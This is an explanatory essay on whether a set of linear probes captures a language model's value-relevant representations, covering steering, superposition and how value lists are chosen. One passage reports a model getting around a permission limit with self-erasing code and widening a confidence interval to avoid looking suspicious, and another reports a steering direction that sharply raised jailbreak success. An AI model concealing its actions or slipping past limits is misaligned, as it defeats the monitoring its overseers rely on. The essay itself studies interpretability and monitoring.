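# Do the probes cover the values? Judging whether a finite set of probed directions captures a language model's value-relevant geometry

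## What a probe reads, and what it would mean to have enough of them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and carries out tasks. As it does this, it makes choices, such as whether to soften an unwelcome truth or whether to follow an order. Researchers who want to know what governs those choices can question the model or watch what it does. They can also fit a probe, which is a simple function that turns the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer into a reading for one concept, such as honesty or cruelty.

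Nobody can list every concept that might matter. If a researcher runs forty probes on a model and finds no alarming reading, the model may have no alarming values, or it may have one that nobody built a probe for. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to judge the probe set itself, which requires a little geometry.

### Directions, and two ways to find one

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed models including OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, and its 7B version for moral concepts. The 1B model has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers, while the 7B model has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Each activation is therefore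 a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector of length one in that space, and we can measure how far any activation extends along it.

To find a direction for honesty, a researcher collects honest and dishonest texts, runs the model on them and stores the activations. The simplest method, called the difference of means, subtracts the average activation of the dishonest texts from the average of the honest ones. The other common method fits a linear classifier by choosing a weight for each number in the activation h to make the weighted sum w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … high for honest texts and low for dishonest ones. These weights, scaled to length one, also form a direction.

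The recipes can give different directions. In an invented model with two numbers per activation, honest texts average (3, 2) and dishonest ones (1, 1), so the difference of means points along (2, 1). But the first number also varies with something irrelevant, such as how formal the text is. Within each group, the first number has variance 4 and the second has variance 1, and the two vary independently. A good classifier gives the noisier number less weight. The Fisher discriminant, the best linear classifier under simple assumptions, divides each component of the mean difference by its within-group variance, which gives (2/4, 1/1), the same direction as (1, 2). (If the numbers were correlated, it would multiply the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix instead.) The two directions are 37 degrees apart.

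A text with activation (3.5, 0.5) scores 7.5 along the difference of means, (2, 1). That is above the halfway mark of 5.5 between the two groups, so the text counts as honest. Along the discriminant, (1, 2), it scores 4.5, which is below the halfway mark of 5, so it counts as dishonest. Over many texts, the discriminant does better. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a random honest text outscores a random dishonest one with probability 0.84 along the discriminant and 0.80 along the difference of means. This probability is called the AUC and is the usual measure of how well a probe performs, with 0.5 being chance.

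Real probes work with far more dimensions and often with little data. Reblitz-Richardson fitted 2,049 parameters to 64 training texts per concept. Many different weightings can separate so few texts perfectly, so Reblitz-Richardson refitted each probe on 200 resamples to check whether its direction stayed stable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the averaging method at a larger scale. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. They then removed the main axes along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

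All of this assumes that the concept has a direction, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects both supporting cases and exceptions. It also describes a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for "black piece" against "white piece" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 percent. A probe may therefore fail because the researcher has defined the concept differently from the way the model encodes it.

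### Projection, span and steering

The amount of an activation h along a unit direction w is w·h, and the vector (w·h)w is the projection of h onto w. The span of several directions is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling them and adding the results. The projection of an activation onto the span of all the probed directions contains everything the probes can detect. No probe responds to the remainder, however large it is.

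A few directions span only a tiny part of a high-dimensional space. With k independent directions in d dimensions, a random vector has on average k/d of its squared length inside the span, which is 0.3 percent for six directions in 2,048 dimensions. Concepts, however, are not random vectors. Reblitz-Richardson's six probes cover the categories of Moral Foundations Theory from psychology (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority, sanctity), and their directions partly align, with an average cosine of 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees.

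Reblitz-Richardson then fitted new probes to dilemmas that set two of the categories at odds, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to give a dying patient a painkiller. The plane spanned by the directions for those two categories contained 2.7 times as much of a dilemma's direction as the plane of a mismatched pair, but most of the dilemma's direction still lay outside it. Some of that remainder may be noise, since each dilemma probe was fitted to only 20 scenarios, but the result suggests that probes for care and for authority may not also cover a conflict between them.

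In steering, the researcher adds some of w to the activation, rather than measuring how much is there, and lets the model continue computing. A common form replaces h with h + a‖h‖w, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and a sets the strength. In the two-number model, the activation (3, 4) has length 5, so steering along the difference of means with a = 0.2 adds one unit of (0.89, 0.45) and yields (3.89, 4.45). If the model's behaviour changes, the direction has some causal influence on it.

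### Readable and used

*BACH-V* (2026), a study of value probes, builds its method on the idea that a direction good for reading a concept is also good for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this idea for truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that the best probe was not the best steering direction in any of them. They tried a range of directions between the discriminant and the difference of means, holding the side effect on neutral text constant. Steering worked better closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The two-number example shows why this can happen. The discriminant tilts away from the difference of means to avoid irrelevant variation, which helps with reading the concept but gives no reason to expect better steering.

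The larger worry is that a model may carry information it never uses. A probe can even succeed by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers run control tasks with random labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. To test whether the model relies on a concept that a probe can read, they delete the concept's direction and check whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

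Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this feature by feature. They took a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and studied it while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions. They then ranked the features by their weight in the probe, and again by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. The top hundred of each ranking had 12 features in common. Removing shared features flipped up to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1 percent for random features. Almost all the flips were from "True" to "False", and they made the answers no more accurate. So even the features the model used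 carried evidence that a statement is true, which is not the same as a disposition to be honest.

The gap between reading and steering was wider still in the Pythia family of open models. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, could read a target variable almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint tested, yet steering along the reading direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. The models may still use the information, because Xun tried only the gentlest form of steering, a single push at one layer. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works reliably for some behaviours and poorly for others, and suggests that it fails where a straight line is a poor approximation of the model's representation. A null result from steering is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a concept.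 There is better evidence that the model uses the concept when a push has more effect than pushes along unrelated directions.

### What makes a concept value-relevant

A feature counts as value-relevant only if it bears on the model's own choices between better and worse outcomes. Any capable model has to represent cruelty to follow a crime novel, so finding that representation doesn't show whether the model is cruel.

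Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, distinguish description from evaluation with the example of ice cream, which a model may represent as cold or as good. They set three tests for an evaluative direction: it should predict what the model prefers, its reading should shift when the preference shifts, and steering along it should change choices. Few value probes have passed all three, but the probe they built did. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, computed a utility for each task from the choices, and fitted the probe to the utilities. On unseen tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87. With the ordinary assistant, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.5 points below benign ones; when a prompt gave the model an evil persona, it scored them 1.2 points above. A control probe fitted to a separate text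 encoder, which processed only the wording, did not show this reversal. Steering along the probe's direction moved the chance of the model picking a given task from about 1 percent to about 99 percent, while a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Many probe readings fall short of this because they track the subject of the text. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, built sets of honest text that has the surface features of deception, and two published deception probes wrongly flagged text in these sets as deceptive. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, could predict the topic area of a prompt from Llama-3.1-8B's internal states with an AUC of 0.999. Their best probe for what the model would do next reached an AUC of 0.801, and its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome.

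But the same direction can both represent something the model knows about and influence the model's choices. Anthropic's emotion vectors respond to the feelings of users and fictional characters as readily as to anything about the assistant. Yet when Sofroniew and colleagues steered with the "blissful" vector while the model considered an activity, the activity's Elo rating (a score computed from pairwise choices, as in chess) rose by 212 points on average. Steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77 percent after the first shift and about 15 percent after the second. A high reading on such a probe may therefore reflect the user's grief or something that is about to sway the model, and we can't tell which from the reading alone.

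### Three senses of "enough"

With these distinctions in place, "enough probes" can mean three things:

- **List coverage** is the number of value concepts that matter and have a working probe, divided by the number that matter.
- **Span coverage** is the share of value-relevant variation in the activations that lies in the probed span. If v is the value-relevant part of an activation, measured from its average, and Pv is the projection of v onto the span, span coverage is the mean of ‖Pv‖² divided by the mean of ‖v‖².
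- **Behavioural coverage** is the share of the model's value-relevant choices that the probe readings suffice to predict.

An invented model's choices depend on four concepts: honesty, cruelty, obedience, and favouritism towards the company that built it. Working probes exist for the first three, so list coverage is 3/4. Favouritism has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and accounts for only 3 percent of the value-relevant variance, so span coverage is 97 percent. If the model makes 100 comparisons between the company's product and a rival's, and favouritism alone settles 60 of them, behavioural coverage is 40 percent. (Guessing would get about half of those 60 right, so raw accuracy would be about 70 percent and would overstate the probes' coverage.) On 100 everyday requests that don't involve the company, the same probes might score 98.

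If favouritism instead lies within the probed span, span coverage rises to 100 percent and list coverage stays at 3/4. If its direction equals 0.8 times the obedience direction minus 0.6 times the honesty direction, and those two are at right angles, ten units of favouritism appear as +8 on obedience and −6 on honesty. A researcher who reads the probes one at a time would conclude that the model is obedient and rather dishonest. We should expect such overlaps if layers store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

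Behavioural coverage can also be high when the probes miss most of what drives the behaviour. Another model might refuse cruel requests because of an unprobed representation of legal risk. If every cruel request in the test is also illegal, the cruelty probe predicts the refusals perfectly, even though the representation that drives them may lie mostly outside the span of the probed directions. The probe would then wrongly predict that the model refuses requests that are cruel but legal.

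### What a quiet probe set is worth

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suspects that Anthropic's emotion probes catch only the part of the model's representation of its situation that lines up with human emotion words. The probes cannot detect anything orthogonal to all 171 of their directions. Peiris points to two episodes in Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model got around a permission limit with code that then erased itself; in the other, it widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic reported that sparse-autoencoder features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but it did not report emotion-probe readings for either episode. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on both. If the readings stay flat while the concealment features are active, the relevant structure lies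 outside the span of the emotion directions, and a monitor based on those directions would have missed it.

So when a probe set doesn't react to a model, that is evidence of good values only to the extent that the set would have reacted to bad ones. Say a researcher initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has some dangerous value. The set reacts 90 percent of the time when the model has a dangerous value that the set covers, and 5 percent of the time otherwise. If the set covers every dangerous value the model might have and doesn't react, Bayes' rule lowers the probability from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. If it covers a third of them, all equally likely, the probability falls only to 7.2 percent. If it covers none of them, the probability stays at 10 percent, no matter how many probes the set contains.

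## How many features a layer can hold, and why spanning it is not enough

A layer whose activations have 4,096 numbers has only 4,096 independent directions, so a researcher could add probes until they span the whole layer. That would be enough if every feature had its own dimension. But under superposition a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so even probes that span the layer don't determine which features produced an activation.

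### Storing a feature and reading it

In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to one another, so if a model stores more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. This seems to hold for language, since any one sentence touches on only a few of the possible topics.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into a claim about storing and a claim about reading. Under *linear representation*, an activation f is a sum of vectors, one per feature, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present:

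f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m = Az

Here z_j is the strength of feature j, a_j is its representation vector, and the matrix A has these vectors as its columns. Under *linear accessibility*, each feature i also has a probe vector b_i, and the reading b_i·f comes within a small error ε of z_i. Putting the sum into the reading gives

b_i·f = z₁(b_i·a₁) + z₂(b_i·a₂) + … + z_m(b_i·a_m)

One term is the feature's own strength times b_i·a_i, a factor that should be close to 1. The other terms are interference from the other active features, each of which raises or lowers the reading in proportion to its overlap with the probe vector.

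A good probe vector is nearly at right angles to the *other* features' representation vectors, but it need not point along its own feature's vector. Suppose a model represents "cat" by (1, 0) and "happy" by (0.6, 0.8), so a text about a happy cat has the activation (1.6, 0.8). Reading this activation along the cat vector gives 1.6 instead of 1, because the "happy" vector adds 0.6 in that direction. The probe vector (1, −0.75) is at right angles to "happy" and gives exactly 1, although it points 37 degrees away from the cat vector.

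A probe vector can be much further than that from the representation vector of its feature. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the two are, for example, 84 degrees apart for every feature, while all the representation vectors lie within about 26 degrees of one another, and every probe still reads accurately. At 84 degrees, only 1 percent of the squared length of a representation vector lies along its probe, so a span built from probe vectors may contain little of what those probes detect. The construction needs long vectors and many more dimensions; if all the vectors have a length close to 1, each probe vector has to lie close to its representation vector. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for steering, and the distinction between probe and representation vectors still gives one reason why.

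A model can also store a feature that no linear probe reads well. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two on-or-off features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that the activation is z₁ − z₂. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can recover the first feature from z₁ − z₂ and the second from z₂ − z₁, except when both are on. If each feature is independently on 1 percent of the time, this recovers 99 percent of the variance in each. The best linear probe recovers half, however rare the features are. A poor linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

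### How many features fit

Suppose at most k features are active at once, each with a strength between −1 and 1. If every probe overlaps every other feature by less than ε/k, the total interference stays below ε. We then need to know how many unit vectors fit into d dimensions with overlaps that small.

Garg and colleagues get a lower limit on this number by choosing random vectors and using each one both to represent a feature and to probe for it. In many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, and the chance that they overlap by more than μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Adding this chance up over all pairs shows that a suitable arrangement exists when m is below exp(dμ²/4). With μ = ε/k, about k² log m dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor that depends on ε.

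A layer in the larger OLMo model has 4,096 dimensions. If five features are active at once and ε = 0.5, which is just enough to tell a feature that is fully on from one that is off, then μ is 0.1 and the formula allows about 28,000 features. With 8,192 dimensions it allows about 780 million, because m grows exponentially with d, so doubling d squares m.

No other arrangement needs far fewer dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary, even if the probe vectors differ from the representation vectors. Their proof uses the table of all overlaps b_i·a_j. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 and all others close to 0, and a large table of that kind requires many dimensions. With too few, some probe overlaps noticeably with at least 2k other features. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction, so a text that activates those k together makes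 the reading wrong by more than ε. Adding a threshold or a ReLU to the probe doesn't change how the required number of dimensions grows.

The k² factor sharply reduces the number of features the random construction can guarantee. With ten active features instead of five, it guarantees fewer features than there are dimensions. The bound is this strict because the readings must be right for every possible combination of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that about k log m dimensions are enough if the readings only have to be right for a typical input. Without noise, Vompa's condition is d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ), where δ is the chance of failure. For 4,096 dimensions, twenty active features, ε = 0.5 and a 1 percent chance of failure, it allows about 660 million features.

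Non-linear decoding can recover every combination exactly with about k log(m/k) dimensions. Vompa notes that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can do this kind of decoding over several layers. A model could therefore use features packed too tightly for a linear probe, though this doesn't show that trained models do.

The number of dimensions in a layer sets no useful limit on the number of value concepts it can hold. If the 4,096-dimensional layer held 28,000 value features that all mattered, working probes for 4,096 of them could span the whole layer. Span coverage would then be 100 percent, but list coverage would be under 15 percent.

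### What an unprobed feature does to the readings

A probe's reading sums contributions from all the features in the model, whether or not anyone has built probes for them. If the honesty probe reads 0.6, honesty may be present at strength 0.6, or it may be present at strength 1 together with an unprobed feature that also has strength 1 and overlaps the probe by −0.4.

Fitting the probe removes some of this overlap, because the classifier tilts away from unrelated features that vary among its training texts. But fitting doesn't reduce the overlap with a feature that is never active in those texts. A probe trained on everyday conversations may therefore measure honesty accurately in them but go wrong when an unusual state of the model activates a feature absent from the training texts.

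### Three features in a plane

The smallest example needs only two dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe an arrangement, which also turns up in small trained models, of three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair has an overlap of −0.5, and the three vectors add up to zero. Suppose they represent honesty, obedience and flattery. The researcher has probes for honesty and obedience, along a₁ and a₂, but has never thought of flattery.

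The two probe directions span the plane, so this probe set has perfect span coverage. It accounts for all the variance in the activations and leaves no remainder for any text. If the model is in a state of pure flattery, however, its activation is a₃ and both probes read −0.5. Because the three vectors sum to zero, a₃ equals −a₁ − a₂, which is exactly the activation that honesty and obedience would produce if both were at −1. A researcher who trusts the probes will report dishonesty and disobedience instead of flattery.

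| Honesty | Obedience | Flattery | Honesty reading | Obedience reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Better probes don't help. The researcher could correct for the overlap between honesty and obedience, as in the cat example, by choosing each probe vector at right angles to the other probed feature, which gives (1, 0.58) for honesty and (0, 1.15) for obedience. These probes separate the two features perfectly, but both give −1 for pure flattery, and the false account now fits the activation exactly.

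The two readings here determine the activation exactly, because two numbers are enough to fix a point in a plane. The researcher still doesn't know that this point means flattery. A predictor trained on the readings and the model's behaviour could learn this, but only if its training data included cases of flattery.

The same problem arises in any number of dimensions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, prove that when there are more than d concept directions in d dimensions, different mixtures of concepts produce the same vector. They use this to explain why steering is erratic. For each prompt, they took the difference between two activations, one with an instruction to express a concept and one without. If that difference determined the mixture of concepts, prompts with similar differences should respond to steering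 at similar strengths. In Gemma-2B-IT, they found no meaningful relationship (a correlation of −0.034). Differences in the hidden mixtures would explain this, but so would other differences between the prompts.

### What sparsity would rescue, and what it needs

The readings in the plane are ambiguous because the researcher has allowed any combination of feature strengths. Two restrictions would narrow the possibilities. Features may be *non-negative*, meaning that flattery, for example, can be present or absent but cannot have a negative strength. They may also be *sparse*, meaning that only a few are active at once.

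If all three directions are known, these restrictions let us recover one or two active features. Shi and colleagues show that when only one feature is active, reading along all three vectors and replacing negative results with zero recovers it exactly, at any strength. For example, pure flattery gives −0.5, −0.5 and 1, which becomes 0, 0 and 1. When two features are active, non-negativity still leaves only one possible answer. The method fails when all three are active. At equal strength they cancel and produce the same activation as no features at all, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

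A researcher with only two directions benefits much less from the same assumptions. Replacing negative readings with zero turns −0.5 and −0.5 into 0 and 0, so the step meant to remove interference also removes the only sign of flattery. A standard sparse decoder has a similar problem, because it picks the explanation with the smallest total strength among the directions it is given. Flattery at 1 has a total of 1, while honesty and obedience at −1 each have a combined total of 2, so the decoder would choose flattery if it had that direction. With only the honesty and obedience directions, it can only return the wrong explanation.

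If honesty and obedience can't be negative, they can't produce two negative readings, so a researcher who sees two can still tell that something else is affecting them. But this works only when the unprobed feature is stronger than the weaker of the two probed ones. With honesty and obedience at 1 and flattery at 0.5, the readings are the same as for honesty and obedience at 0.5 with no flattery, so the researcher can't detect the flattery. Even when both readings are negative, they don't show which feature is missing.

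In principle, the missing directions could be found from the activations alone, without labels. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that features are sparse and non-negative, that their directions are not too entangled, and that the texts cover every combination of features richly enough. Under these assumptions, there is only one economical way to decompose the activations into features. Any smaller list of features that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features for some text.

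Peng and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the features found by a dictionary of roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 entries. But the theorem is about a complete list of features, and the researcher doesn't know how long that list is. No method can separate two features that always occur together in the data, either. If a model had only ever been obedient and flattering at the same time, the two would look like one feature until one occurred without the other.

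### How many there really are

The real number of value features is probably much smaller than the number a layer could hold. A feature can influence a choice only if the model computes with it, and computing with features takes more capacity than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of problems, including logical operations on pairs of features, a network with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. For 4,096 neurons that is roughly 1.4 million, if we ignore constants and take the logarithm to base 2. Shi and colleagues caution that the bound applies to a network design that must be able to carry out every task in a large family. It doesn't directly limit a network trained for one purpose. Still, a limit in the millions is far below an exponential one, and only some of those features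 would bear on values.

A model may also need very few features. Some measurements suggest that differences between a model's personas take up only a handful of dimensions, and many directions seem to have no effect on behaviour. But few dimensions don't imply few features, since the plane held three features in two dimensions and could have held more. A low-dimensional space is easier to span, but its features may still be hard to list.

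A more promising reply is that related features share directions, so a probe for one partly covers its neighbours. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia passages, using a 10,000-word vocabulary. Words with related meanings formed clusters when compressed into 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights, as language model training commonly does. The months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lay near "December". Interference between such words is useful because the presence of one is evidence for the other.

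If values behave in the same way, a cruelty probe should also respond to spite and contempt, and a moderately long list might leave few gaps. But readings can be wrong when things that usually occur together appear separately. Suppose "Christmas" and "December" usually occur together and share one dimension equally, so each word's reading comes half from itself and half from the other. When both are present, both correctly read 1. When "Christmas" appears without "December", both read 0.5 instead of 1 and 0. For a model's values, the unusual combinations may matter most, such as a lie told out of loyalty or cruelty in a polite tone. A probe that relied on the usual combination would be least reliable in those cases.

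Finally, a model may store fewer features than the bound on its capacity allows. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) shows experimentally that narrow toy models leave some features out altogether, even when all features are equally common and important. Wider models represent more of them, until every feature has a vector. So when a researcher fails to find a value concept, the model may not represent it or the search may have missed it, and we can't determine which from the theory.

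Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers call capacity. They conclude that "how many features does a model have?" has no answer until someone specifies whether to count features the model represents, features a given decoder can read together, or features the model computes. The size of a dictionary fitted to the activations doesn't answer the question, because the researcher chooses that size. Shi and colleagues found no report, for any trained language model, of how many features per dimension a stated decoder can recover from a stated list.

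*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the number of features from how activity is spread over the entries of a sparse autoencoder. If entry i has a share p_i of the total activity, the effective number of features is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), the exponential of the Shannon entropy. Ten entries with equal shares count as ten features. If nine entries split 99 percent of the activity equally and the tenth has the remaining 1 percent, the effective number is 9.3. A value that the model rarely activates therefore adds very little to the count, however much it matters when it is active.

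## Choosing which value concepts to probe

Any list of value concepts is partial, so it helps to treat it as a sample and ask which population it came from. For example, the 171 emotion words behind Anthropic's emotion vectors are a sample of English words for feelings, which isn't the same as a sample of whatever influences Claude's choices.

A source of value concepts tends to leave out a whole kind of concept at once. A list with half of all value concepts therefore may not contain about half of the dangerous ones, as it would if the omissions were random. Researchers can draw on four main sources: theories of human values, language models, records of real conversations, and developers' own documents. Each is likely to leave out different kinds of concepts.

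### Theories of human values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorted human values into ten types: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. His theory places them on a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. A later version has 19 values, and some researchers add a twentieth, objectivity. The other common choice is Moral Foundations Theory, which has six categories.

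These lists are short and come with definitions and tested questionnaires. But they are drawn from what matters to people, and a language model could have priorities that few people need a word for, such as pleasing an automated grader or favouring the company that built it. Even honesty is not a separate entry among the ten values or the six moral foundations.

Some evidence suggests that models don't belong to the population these theories describe. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed 106 models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on Schwartz's ten dimensions. Most of the models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. This shows that models weigh human values in unusual proportions. They may also have values of another kind, which the comparison couldn't detect because it used only the ten human dimensions.

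### What the circle of values can validate

Researchers can also check whether a model's directions fit Schwartz's theory, which predicts that directions for neighbouring values should be similar and directions for conflicting values should point opposite ways.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) checked this for the ten values, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had the model answer 26,334 questions from real users, first with no system prompt and then with an instruction to prioritise a given value. Another model judged whether each answer expressed the value. For each value, they took the difference in mean activations between answers that expressed it and answers that didn't. This gave an "intrinsic" direction from the answers without a system prompt and a "prompted" direction from the answers with the instruction. From each pair they computed a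 shared axis, the direction the two have most in common.

Two principal components (the directions along which a set of vectors varies most) accounted for 72.5 percent of the variance among the ten shared axes. Ten unrelated directions would give about 22 percent, since ten points vary in at most nine dimensions. When plotted on these two components, the values formed clusters that matched the theory's broader groups. Steering along the intrinsic directions raised the model's score for the corresponding value on Schwartz's questionnaire by an average of 1.7 points on a six-point scale, and steering along the prompted directions raised it by an average of 2.2.

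Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) ran a finer test in *Steering Geometry*, using twenty values and about 26,000 contrasting examples. Twenty values evenly spaced on a circle are 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts a cosine of 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. They compared these predictions with the measured cosines for all 190 pairs. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, before any training as an assistant, the rank correlation was 0.46 for difference-of-means directions and 0.51 for directions built from sparse-autoencoder features. The ordinary correlation for the sparse-autoencoder directions was also 0.51, so the circle explains about a quarter of the variation in their cosines.

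In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the two rank correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33. The circle is therefore clearer before developers shape the assistant's choices, which suggests that much of it comes from the way people write about values. A direction can also fail the test and still be useful. Directions that Abootorabi and colleagues optimised to produce the desired answers had no significant correlation with the circle, but they steered their target values about as well as the directions that fitted it. Steering along the directions that fitted the circle tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposed ones, while the optimised directions had less predictable effects on other values.

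When a set of directions recovers the circle, we have some reason to think that they represent the meaning of the values on the list. We learn nothing about values that aren't on the list, because the test uses only the cosines between listed directions. Suppose a model has four values spaced evenly around a circle, and the researcher finds all four directions exactly, so the fit is perfect. If the model also has a direction for favouring its developer, at right angles to the other four, the cosines between those four don't change and the fit is still perfect.

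The test can't detect even a deliberate omission. If we delete every second value from a perfect circle of twenty, the remaining ten still form a circle, with 36 degrees between neighbours. Han and colleagues recovered the circle using a list that had no entry for objectivity.

Han and colleagues also found a direction that isn't on the list. For each value, they subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one. The ten differences were similar to one another, with an average cosine of 0.48. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the average difference raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) on one benchmark from 13.3 to 97.2 percent. They interpret this direction as compliance with instructions. It clearly bears on choices between better and worse outcomes, but even conformity, the closest of Schwartz's values, doesn't quite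 describe it. Since the direction is an average of differences between directions they already had, it was within the span of those directions, but they noticed it only because they had extracted each value in two ways.

The evidence of a predicted structure is weaker for moral foundations. The theory separates categories that protect individuals (care, fairness, liberty) from those that bind groups (loyalty, authority, sanctity). Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this split in the OLMo models, but there are only ten ways to divide six categories into two sets of three, so the test could not produce a p-value below 0.10. Abootorabi and colleagues used a revised version of the theory with a different grouping and found a small effect, with cosines up to 0.10 higher within groups than between them.

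### Lists written by a language model

A language model can propose hundreds of value concepts in a few minutes, but its list will favour concepts that people have often written about. The list is likely to omit dispositions without a common name and anything the model has learned not to mention. If the model under test writes the list, the researcher will miss the same concepts it leaves out.

Researchers often give the model a set of candidate values to start from. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate questions about climate policy on twelve candidate dimensions drawn from the literature on Schwartz's values and moral foundations. Many of the annotations were correlated, so they compressed the twelve dimensions to four, which captured 82.5 percent of the variance: accuracy, technology and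 economics, social justice, and future ethics. The list suited their purpose of steering answers about climate policy, but as a probe set it would miss the values that the original theories leave out.

The compression step is also risky when the purpose is to find dangerous values. For example, obedience to the user and obedience to the developer might receive the same label in 98 percent of conversations, because users and developers rarely want different things. Merging the two values would lose almost no variance, but the researcher couldn't use the resulting probe to determine whose orders the model follows when they conflict.

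### Values catalogued from conversations

Researchers can look at the values a model expresses in use, rather than asking what it might value. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet name the values expressed in Claude's responses. This produced 3,307 distinct values, from "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4 percent of the conversations, to "filial piety".

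The catalogue includes values that the psychological theories leave out. All of Schwartz's values had a counterpart in it, but more than half of the value expressions were practical or epistemic. Few of the human frameworks that Huang and colleagues examined contain entries such as "logical coherence". A researcher who started from Schwartz's values would therefore have missed many of the values Claude expresses most often.

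The values it misses are rare ones. Three quarters of the values it found appeared in less than 0.04 percent of conversations, or about 120. Undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly appeared in about 0.01 percent, or 30 conversations, and helped the team find possible jailbreaks. A value expressed in one conversation in a million would have had about a one in four chance of appearing in the sample at all. If it did appear, the privacy filter, which removes anything found in only one or a few conversations, would have deleted it.

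More data would help with rare values but not with hidden ones. The catalogue contains only values visible in the text of responses, so it would miss a motive that the model conceals. Because the sample came from a chat product, it would also miss a value that affects the model only when it works as an agent with access to a company's servers. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values represented the conversations accurately 98.8 percent of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how many other values Claude overlooked when it labelled the conversations.

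In *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), Anthropic merged the catalogue's 3,307 values into 339 and had Claude mark each as present or absent in 309,815 newer conversations, spread over three models and twenty languages. It then looked for a few axes that summarise which values appear together. The four main axes, one of which contrasts warmth with rigour, captured 15 percent of the variation.

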